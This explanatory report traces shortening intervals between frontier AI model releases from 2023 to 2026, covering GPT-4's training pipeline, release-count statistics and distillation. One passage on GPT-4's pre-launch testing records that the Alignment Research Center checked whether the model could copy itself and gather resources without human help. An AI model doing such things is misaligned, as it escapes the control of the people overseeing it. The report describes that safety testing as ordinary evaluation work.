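# Shortening intervals between frontier AI model releases since 2023, and their causes

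## How a frontier model is made, with GPT-4 as the example

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest publicly known when it is released. The usual early example is GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, ranks language models on an index built from many benchmarks. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. By 2026 new versions were arriving much faster. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February of that year, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. A developer's release interval is the number of days between its successive frontier releases.

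Developers could shorten that interval by training faster, making several products from one training run, running projects in parallel, or testing for less time before launch. These all look the same from outside, since in each case a new model appears sooner than the last one did. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens between the decision to build a model and the day customers can use it.

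### Pretraining

GPT-4 is a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining is the first stage of its training and uses most of the computing power. The developer feeds in a passage, compares the function's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers inside the function so that it gives that token a slightly higher probability. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model.

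Preparation begins long before the training run. OpenAI said in its launch post for GPT-4 that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. About a year before the launch, it trained an earlier model, GPT-3.5, to test the new system, and fixed the bugs it found.

Testing on small models first was worth the time because nobody tunes a training run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained a series of small models by the same method, measured each one's loss (its error at predicting text), and fitted the curve loss = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used and c is the loss that would remain however much was used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.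 OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results.

The length of the training run is not public because OpenAI gave no start date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, gives August 2022 as the end of training. This must mean pretraining, since fine-tuning continued for months afterwards. *GPT-4*, an unofficial page on the commentary site LifeArchitect, puts the start in May 2022, which would make the run about three months long.

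### Post-training

A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce a right answer, a wrong answer or another question, because the text it learned from contains all of these. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns it into something people can use.

For GPT-4, OpenAI first paid people to write examples of good replies and trained the model to imitate them. The same workers then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. It then used the reward model's scores to adjust GPT-4 through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. For refusals, OpenAI also used GPT-4 itself as a grader, with a written rubric for sorting replies into categories such as a refusal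 in the right style or a reply with forbidden content.

Post-training greatly changed GPT-4's behaviour but barely changed its ability. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. It warned in the launch post that this kind of training lowers exam scores unless the developer works to prevent it. Post-training did improve truthfulness. On a test built from popular misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large gain came from post-training. But in 2023, a company that wanted a model better at mathematics or law had to pretrain a new one. This became less necessary with the reasoning models of late 2024.

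Post-training can take months while using almost no computing power. DeepSeek (2024) reports that training its model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), of which post-training took 5,000, or about two and a half hours on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. The calendar time goes into collecting human judgements. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, and in each round collected new human comparisons of the latest versions' replies before training again. A developer can speed this up by replacing the human judgements with automatic ones, but not much by buying more chips. Most of Llama 3's post-training examples already came from models.

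### Testing and launch

In August 2022, the month GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists to attack the model. More than fifty people, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education, tested early versions and reported what they could make the model do. OpenAI turned some of the findings into new training data, for instance to make the model refuse requests for dangerous chemical syntheses, and tested the model again as it added each layer of safeguards. Because post-training and testing were interleaved, any division of the months between them would be arbitrary.

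One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It judged the versions it saw ineffective at this. But it never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and it didn't have permission to fine-tune the model for the task. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. The schedule seems long by later standards, but it left little time to test the version that customers got.

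OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4, partly because it worried about racing between developers and falling safety standards. It also hired forecasters with good track records to estimate how the way it launched the model would affect the race. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would slow the race. OpenAI released it anyway, describing the launch as a balance between limiting risk and learning from real use. Because no technical step required the full six months, competitive pressure could later shorten this period.

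OpenAI released GPT-4 in stages. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access with a usage cap, software developers joined a waiting list, and a single partner company tested image input. A frontier model's "release date" is therefore the first of several dates, and who can use the model on that day varies between launches.

GPT-4 was released 195 to 225 days after its training run ended, depending on which day in August 2022 the run finished. If the unofficial start date is right, that is about twice as long as pretraining took.

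### Why successors were slow

The obvious explanation for GPT-4's long reign is that training such a model takes ages. Published run lengths give this only partial support.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta did not state how long the run took, but Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page carrying Meta's figures, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. That comes to 78 days if every chip worked throughout. Meta also reported 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, at about 400 trillion per second from each chip, which gives a similar estimate of 67 days without interruptions. Training was interrupted 466 times in one 54-day stretch, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions, but Meta still kept the machines doing useful training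 more than 90% of the time. The run probably took somewhat longer than 78 days, because Meta also used a configuration with half as many chips.

Dividing GPU-hours by the number of chips again gives 54 days of pretraining for DeepSeek-V3. This excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek pointed out.

The length of a training run depends more on how many chips the developer can devote to it than on the size of the model. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models trained on a new cluster, estimates 215 days of training for a model with 40 billion parameters. Llama 3's flagship has ten times as many parameters and took well under half the time.

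With enough hardware, pretraining could be done in two or three months, so it doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 stayed on top for a year. Rivals were also starting from far behind. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best published results of other language models under similar conditions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the best outside model, one of Google's, scored 70.7%. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and the best outside model 26.2%. OpenAI also declined to publish the model's size, hardware, computing power or training method, citing competition as one reason. Rivals knew such a model was possible, but they had to work out how to build one themselves.

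To catch up with GPT-4, Meta trained its Llama 3 flagship with almost fifty times the computing power it had used for the largest Llama 2 model, which came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. This required moving training from its research supercomputer to its production data centres and writing new software to coordinate 16,000 chips. In July 2024, Meta described the model as comparable in quality to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released sixteen months earlier and finished pretraining nearly two years earlier.

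OpenAI, the leader, was short of chips too. It expected to be "severely capacity constrained" in serving GPT-4, so it rationed access. Serving customers takes chips, so a popular release leaves fewer for training the next model. For Chinese developers, the shortage had a political cause. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

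### How the stages add up to an interval

Suppose pretraining takes 4 months, post-training 2 and testing 1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer's release interval then depends on how it schedules these stages.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Months per release |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model for every release | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |
| One base model for four releases | (4 + 4 × 3) / 4 | 4 |
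| The same, with the next base model pretrained in parallel | 2 + 1 | 3 |

In the second row, the developer pretrains one base model and then does post-training and testing four times, taking three months each time. In general, if pretraining takes P months, everything after it takes T months, and each base model yields n releases, the average interval is P/n + T. In the third row, the interval is just T, because the developer pretrains the next base model while still working on releases from the old one. This works as long as the new base model is ready before the old one's releases run out (here the developer has twelve months to do four months' work) and there are enough chips to train one model while developing and serving another.

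The interval between releases has fallen from seven months to three, although every stage takes as long as before. A base model still takes seven months to reach its first customer. A shorter interval is therefore weak evidence that developers have learned to make each model in less time. If the same invented company had two post-training teams working half a cycle apart, it could release something every six weeks.

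The result is different for GPT-4's own timetable, with about 3 months for pretraining, based on the unofficial date, and about 7 for the rest. Training a new base model each time gives 10 months per release, using one base model for four releases gives an average of 7.75, and pretraining in parallel gives 7. Reusing the base model would have helped, but most of the wait came after pretraining. Some of that wait was surely due to doing things for the first time, and repeating the same tests should be quicker. Still, a developer in OpenAI's position in 2023 had more to gain from speeding up post-training and testing than from speeding up pretraining.

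### The best length for a training run

Developers could perhaps have shortened the intervals between releases by making training runs shorter. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), written for Epoch AI, offers a way to think about how long a run should last.

A developer with a fixed budget and a target date for a finished model faces a trade-off over when to start training. Starting early allows a longer run that gets through more computation, while starting late lets the developer buy better chips and use better methods, so each dollar does more per day.

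Effective compute per dollar means useful training per dollar, with better hardware and better algorithms both counted. Let it grow at a continuous rate g per year, and assume that whatever the developer has on the starting day is what it is stuck with until the end. A run of length L must begin L years before the deadline, when effective compute per dollar was lower by a factor of e^(−gL). The total is then proportional to

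L × e^(−gL).

The first factor rises with L and the second falls. The slope of their product is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when gL = 1, so the best length is L = 1/g.

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute per dollar triples each year, g is about 1.10 and the best run length is 0.91 years, or 11 months. If it grows tenfold, g is about 2.30 and the best run length is 5 months. Faster growth favors shorter runs because the methods used in a long run become outdated sooner.

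Effective compute also changes rather little near the optimal run length. In the tripling case, a company that badly wants to be first can cut its run from eleven months to six and still get 86% of the effective compute, though a three-month run gets only 57%. This makes 1/g more useful as an upper limit on run length than as a prediction of how long developers will train.

Sevilla and colleagues tried several versions, depending on what one allows to improve while the developer waits:

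| What improves with waiting | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Hardware only | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Budgets matter so much because spending on training was growing much faster than chips were improving, so a developer that waited would have more money to spend. A developer that can add new chips midway through training mostly loses that reason to wait, which is why the last figure is longer than the one above it.

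The algorithm estimate in that table came from image recognition and predates modern language models. Epoch AI later redid the hardware-and-algorithms version with newer figures, in which algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and hardware gives 1.35 times as much per dollar. Together these give growth of about four times a year, so 1/g is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The algorithm figure is the more doubtful of the two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects several estimates of roughly three to four times a year. If the figure is four, the best length drops to about 7 months.

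The simple formula treats progress as smooth, although new chips arrive in generations. It ignores uncertainty, which should make a developer wary of committing its money to one long project. It also assumes the developer owns its chips. A developer that rents a small share of a large cloud would do better to wait until the last moment and then use many chips at once.

The fixed deadline looks like the weakest assumption, since most labs would accept a better model a month late. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many labs start training at different times, so the most heavily trained new model in any quarter will come from whichever lab ran closest to the optimal length, and labs that stray far from it will fall behind. This is persuasive if the labs have similar budgets and if pretraining decides who leads. The second condition was fairly accurate in 2023 but became less so as developers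 learned to get more ability out of post-training. The analysis also leaves out customers. While a system is still in training, its developer earns nothing from it and can't learn how people use it, and both are reasons to stop before the mathematical optimum.

Reported training runs have been much shorter than the nine-month limit. DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days, Llama 3 around 80, and GPT-4 perhaps three months. But Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year across 38 large language models released after 2020, fast enough to reach the limit around 2027. The sample includes only models whose training time is known or can be estimated, so it may miss what more secretive companies do. If it is representative, runs were getting longer over the same years in which companies were releasing new models more often.

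## What the measured gaps show, 2023 to 2026

How much more often companies release frontier models depends heavily on what one counts. For roughly the same stretch of 2026, different lists of OpenAI's models give average release intervals from 23 to 73 days. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as a frontier release. People also measure different things. Some measure how long a model stays the best, some measure how long a company takes to beat its own scores, and most count launches.

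### How long each model stayed in front

No single test can rank models from both 2023 and 2026, because the newer models get nearly perfect scores on the older tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this problem by putting results from more than 50 benchmarks on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its ECI.

Epoch AI then measured how long each record on the index stood. A lead starts when a model is released with a higher ECI than every earlier model, and it ends when another model does the same. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The next longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers). The 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, through June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks.

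The scores and dates that Epoch published with the study are enough to rebuild the whole sequence:

| Leader | Took the lead | Days in front | ECI points above previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 352 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 Apr 2024 | 34 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 38 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
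| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 96 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 98 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 | 2.2 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 55 | 2.2 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 58 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 | 2.1 |
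| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | still leading in June | 3.4 |

This table lists sixteen leaders after GPT-4, one fewer than Epoch counted, probably because the table keeps only the best model released on any one day. On 5 February 2026, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat the previous record.

Models' stays in the top spot became much shorter in the spring of 2024 and have shortened only a little since. The top spot changed six times in 2024, seven times in 2025 and three times in the first half of 2026. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each held it for about five weeks, a shorter time than five of the seven models that took it in 2025.

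In half of the sixteen changes of lead, one OpenAI model replaced another. From April to November 2025, for example, the lead passed from OpenAI's o3 to o3-pro, then to GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Counted by company, OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025, and at least 187 days from December 2025. Google and Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI several times, but many of the short leads measure OpenAI's own release interval and have little to do with rivals catching up. This complicates the suggestion in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the short leads show much fiercer competition.

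Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and the margins of error are wide. GPT-4's ECI is 125.8, with an interval from 121.4 to 133.4. Claude 3 Opus took the lead with 126.9, so it is uncertain when GPT-4's 352-day lead actually ended. Epoch expects that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

A stricter rule would change the leader only when the newcomer's whole uncertainty interval lies above the old leader's. On Epoch's figures, the lead would have changed three times, to o1-mini in September 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. GPT-4 would have led for 548 days, o1-mini for 194 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 261. This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test and probably too strict, because an error in how the index weighs a benchmark can move both models' scores together.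 Still, these longer gaps show that the seven-week figure depends heavily on differences of a point or two.

Old scores also change, because Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. In the data behind Epoch's study, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, so its lead, which had apparently ended after 47 days, was still continuing.

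The choice of release date also affects the measured gaps. Epoch starts Claude 3 Opus's lead on 29 February 2024, the date in the model's version name, although its table gives 4 March as the publication date. Using 4 March lengthens GPT-4's lead only slightly, to 356 days. The publication date for o1 is 5 December 2024, twelve days before the date Epoch used, and starting there would lengthen its lead to 110 days.

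A second index, temperature2, shows much larger changes. Twenty-seven models have taken the lead on it, according to Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that software compiled from other websites at a user's request. The average of the five most recent gaps between leaders was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026.

The 147-day average for late 2024 is less impressive than it looks, because its five gaps stretch back about two years and include GPT-4's long period in the lead. The 16-day average covers only about the last eleven weeks of 2025. The same five-gap average on the ECI was 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 40 by mid-2026. Both indexes show leaders changing faster in 2025 than in 2024, but the average gap at the end of 2025 is three times as long on the ECI, and they differ on whether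 the pace then slowed.

### How long a developer takes to beat its own scores

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used Epoch's archive of benchmark results to work out how often AI developers beat their own records, which a company can do frequently without ever leading the field. They needed the figure to decide how often some benchmarks should publish scores in their computer simulation of AI companies, benchmark makers, customers and regulators.

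Take one developer p and one benchmark b, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the dates on which the developer's best score on that benchmark went up. The measure is

K(p, b) = mean of (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ), in months.

If a company raised its best score in January, March, July and August, the gaps are 2, 4 and 1 months, and their average, K, is 2.3 months.

The sample started with eight developers and 24 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues dropped three benchmarks because outsiders submit so many variants that scores rise without a new flagship model, and a fourth because it updates continuously. For three old benchmarks, they ended the measurement period at the last overall record, since developers already near full marks can only improve slightly. They also required at least two improvements per developer on each benchmark, because measuring a gap takes two.

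These are the medians for the five developers that have held the overall frontier:

| Developer | Median K (months) | Benchmarks | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 17 | 127 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 17 | 117 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 8 | 23 |
| Google | 3.58 | 17 | 74 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 9 | 47 |

This measure is useful because it counts a cheap small model or a rebranded one only if it beats the company's previous best. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic are 78 and 88 days, much longer than most counts of their launches give, which suggests that many launches don't raise the company's best score on a typical benchmark. Meta's long interval is harder to interpret because Meta has results on only nine of the benchmarks.

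Unfortunately K can't show whether anyone sped up. Dave and colleagues pooled everything from 2023 to 2026, and in an average of successive gaps the dates in the middle cancel out:

K = (tₙ − t₁) / (n − 1).

K, the mean gap, depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of records. A developer whose gaps shrank from 12 months to 6 to 3 has the same K, 7 months, as one whose gaps grew from 3 to 6 to 12. This was harmless for the simulation, which needed only one typical gap and used three months. OpenAI's mean, 4.39 months, is well above its median, so some benchmarks must have had very long gaps. GPT-4 scores that no later OpenAI model beat for a year could explain those gaps, but the published averages can't confirm it.

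### Counting launches

Most of the figures people quote come from simpler counts of the industry-wide gap, which is the number of days between successive frontier releases by any developer in a chosen group. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a Substack essay, lists 67 flagship releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, from GPT-4 to mid-July 2026. The average gap was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

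The early numbers are based on very little data. Segreto counted eight releases in 2023, which make seven gaps. One of those gaps is zero because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day.

Segreto also gave average gaps for individual companies: 116, 55 and 29 days for Anthropic in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and 103, 52 and 35 for OpenAI. The dates in Epoch AI's table help identify the launches behind these averages. Anthropic's 116 days is exactly the average gap between Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June and an updated Sonnet on 22 October. Its 2025 average is 55 days if Haiku 4.5, the small model in its series, counts as a flagship, and 68 days if it doesn't. OpenAI's 103 days matches the average gap between GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. Adding the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which led the ECI, lowers the average to 80.

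These averages seem to leave out gaps that cross New Year, and Anthropic's were long, at 125 days in the winter of 2024–25 and 73 days the following winter. Counting each gap in the year it ended changes Anthropic's series to roughly 112, 66 and 35 days. That is a slightly smaller acceleration than Segreto's halving, but still a large one.

Other counts group developers differently. An animated chart that spread on X in September 2026 showed OpenAI and Anthropic together going from a new model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) covered the chart in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) and did its own count for 2026. It found eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days to 22 September, or one every 19 days. It also found at least 28 from ten Chinese developers, which brings the combined gap down to about six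 days.

At the other extreme, Keenable used a tracker of public language models from ten developers that includes many models besides flagships. It has 63 entries for OpenAI alone since 2018.

| Count | Developers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reported by 新智元 | 2 | 73 | – | – | 18 |
| Segreto | 7 | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable | 10 | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

All three rows fall by a factor of between four and five over the period. Their levels differ widely, mostly because of how many developers are in each group and how many of their models count.

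### Why more developers shorten the gap

The average gap between releases across the industry can shrink even if no company speeds up. If five developers each release a model every 100 days, on different days, together they release one every 20 days on average. If five more developers join at the same pace, the average gap drops to 10 days.

In general, what add up are rates. A developer with an interval of d days contributes 1/d releases a day, so the combined gap is

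1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …).

Segreto pointed this out and called the industry figure largely a composition effect. That is certainly true of its level, since no single developer releases a flagship every eight days, but composition explains less of the figure's fall. For a fixed group of two companies that were there throughout, OpenAI and Anthropic, Segreto's own intervals and the same formula give a combined gap of 55 days in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. That gap shrank by a factor of 3.4, and his seven-developer figure shrank by a factor of 3.6 over the same years. At least in this sample, newcomers account for little of the shrinkage after 2024.

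Projections from these curves depend on which curve is used. According to 新智元, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the September chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027. Segreto instead extended each company's own trend and projected daily releases by about 2031 for Anthropic and 2033 for OpenAI. Google, whose gap had widened in 2026, would never reach that pace on its latest trend.

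When a company staggers releases across several product lines, counting them together also makes the average gap shorter than the gap within each line. 新智元 put Anthropic's average gap between releases in the second half of 2026 at 26 days, but the last three Opus models came out 57 and 60 days apart.

### A recount from a dated list

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, has a supplement that lists 338 model releases from January 2025 to October 2026. Nearly all have a month and a source from the developer. The list was made for another purpose, which makes it a useful check on these counts. It can't be used to measure gaps in days, and it starts too late to test the figures for 2023 and 2024. But it includes small models, coding models and open models, so a count based on it doesn't depend on deciding which models are flagships.

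Here are the entries for Segreto's seven developers in the first nine months of each year:

| Developer | Jan–Sep 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 12 |
| Google (Gemini models) | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 |
| Moonshot | 4 | 5 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 44 | 51 |

Models that share an entry count as one. Moonshot's figures omit a few undated models, and xAI's figure for 2026 includes Grok 4.3, which Kadam left undated and Epoch AI dates to April.

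The total number of releases rose by only 16%, which shortened the average gap from 6.2 days to 5.4, whereas Segreto's gap nearly halved between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic supplied six of the seven extra releases, and OpenAI's number fell by one. OpenAI had already released many products in 2025, including small models, coding models, research assistants and two open models. Its flagship count can therefore rise in 2026 while its total number of launches stays flat, and whether that is an acceleration depends on how much weight one gives to the "flagship" label.

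### Which developers sped up

Ethan Mollick, a prominent commentator on AI, remarked that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models faster while other labs weren't, which he connected with AI helping to improve itself. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (June 2026), the most direct attempt to measure this, tested his observation about speed by counting major releases from five developers since the start of 2023. It plotted the number of releases in the latest four quarters to see who was accelerating.

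| Developer | Releases since early 2023 | Releases in the year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

Anthropic's yearly release rate roughly tripled over the period, and OpenAI's more than doubled. SwiftAlerts found no sustained acceleration at the other three companies. Google's rate was flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had released no qualifying model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

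These counts are so small that one launch more or less changes the comparison. SwiftAlerts said it left out point releases (new versions within a numbered series), yet it gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as examples of releases that count. Meta's count of zero looks like a mistake, because the company released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI gives that model an ECI of 154.6, about three points behind the leader at the time. Segreto also missed the release. Kadam lists new versions of Muse Spark in July, August and September, so a count in October would have made Meta look like one of the faster companies.

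Google's burst of releases is also doubtful. Kadam lists only one Gemini model between April and June 2026, and Segreto found that the gap between Google's releases had widened that year.

For the two companies that everyone includes, the average interval in 2026 works out as follows, in days:

| List | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadam, every entry | January–September 2026 | 25 | 23 |
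| Segreto | January to mid-July 2026 | 29 | 35 |
| 新智元 | January–22 September 2026 | 33 | 44 |
| SwiftAlerts | Year to June 2026 | 61 | 73 |

### What holds under every definition

Anthropic's release intervals shortened on every list that allows a comparison over time, whether or not small models are counted and however the winter gaps are treated. The evidence that OpenAI's intervals shortened is good up to 2025. Even with GPT-4 Turbo added to the 2024 list, its average interval fell from 80 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025. A further speed-up in 2026 appears only on lists restricted to flagship models. The counts for Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek are too small or too contradictory to establish a trend.

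GPT-4's long time as the top model is an exception under every rule, even the one that lengthens all the leads. The most popular claim, that the gap halves every year, fits Segreto's flagship counts from 2024 onwards but very little of the other data. The number of times the top model changed barely rose between 2024 and 2025, and the longest list of releases grew by about a sixth in the year when the gap between flagships is said to have almost halved.

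## 2024: models trained from larger models

From March to July 2024, new models ended GPT-4's long lead and made its level of ability much cheaper. Anthropic released the Claude 3 family on 4 March and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, 108 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 18 July. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash on 14 May. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro had come out in February, and Gemini 1.0 the previous December (Velloso and Woodward, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*).

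One possible explanation for this burst is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student takes much less work to train than the teacher did, so a developer with one strong model can quickly make others from it.

Only some of the 2024 models fit this explanation. Google's *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model* states that Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained by distillation from 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini's name and size suggest that GPT-4o was its teacher, but this is a guess. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were their developers' best models when they came out, so any stronger teacher must have been unreleased. Outsiders suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hidden teacher, but Anthropic's chief executive denied it.

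### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They noticed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers contain information about which classes resemble each other. An image classifier that gives "dog" a 90% probability spreads the rest over other animals, with far more on "wolf" than on "turtle". A student model that sees only the label "dog" doesn't get this information.

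The trouble is that most of these probabilities are too small to influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them with a parameter called the temperature, T. If the teacher gives each class i a raw score vᵢ, its softened probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T).

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives example probabilities for a dog picture. Here they are for five animals, rescaled to add up to 100%, with the same figures worked out at a temperature of 5:

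| Animal | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 92% | 45% |
| Wolf | 6% | 26% |
| Fox | 2% | 21% |
| Cat | 0.01% | 7% |
| Turtle | 0.00000001% | 0.5% |

The student has its own raw scores zᵢ, which give probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ) × T² × H(p, q) + λ × H(y, q′),

where H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is lowest when b matches it. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's softened probabilities. The second pulls it towards the correct answer y, using the student's probabilities q′ at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small λ, which makes the teacher matter more than the correct answers.

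The factor T² compensates for softening, which weakens the training signal. The slope of H(p, q) with respect to the student's score zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. With N classes, a high temperature and scores centred on zero, this is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where vᵢ is the teacher's score, so at high temperatures the student is trained to match the teacher's raw scores. Multiplying by T² keeps the two terms in balance when the developer changes the temperature.

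In their first test, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected the one number that set how readily it answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for other digits.

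A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens that could come next. In pretraining, a student model is normally trained only on the token that actually followed. With a teacher model, it gets a probability for every possible token at every position in the text.

### Training on text the teacher writes

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals, or at least to its full list of scores. Training on the teacher's written answers is simpler. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. This works even if the two models come from different companies and divide text into tokens differently.

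The clearest published test is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built largely through reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek used R1 to write 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. It also took one of the same Alibaba base models, with 32 billion parameters, and trained it with RL for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher. These are the percentages of problems solved:

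| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than its RL-trained counterpart on every benchmark, without any RL of its own. DeepSeek expected that adding RL would improve the distilled model substantially.

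The comparison slightly understates the compute needed for distillation, because the student's figure excludes training the teacher. Turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, of which creating the fine-tuning data took only 5,000. A company that already has R1 can ignore the other 142,000, but a company without a teacher has to train one or find someone else's.

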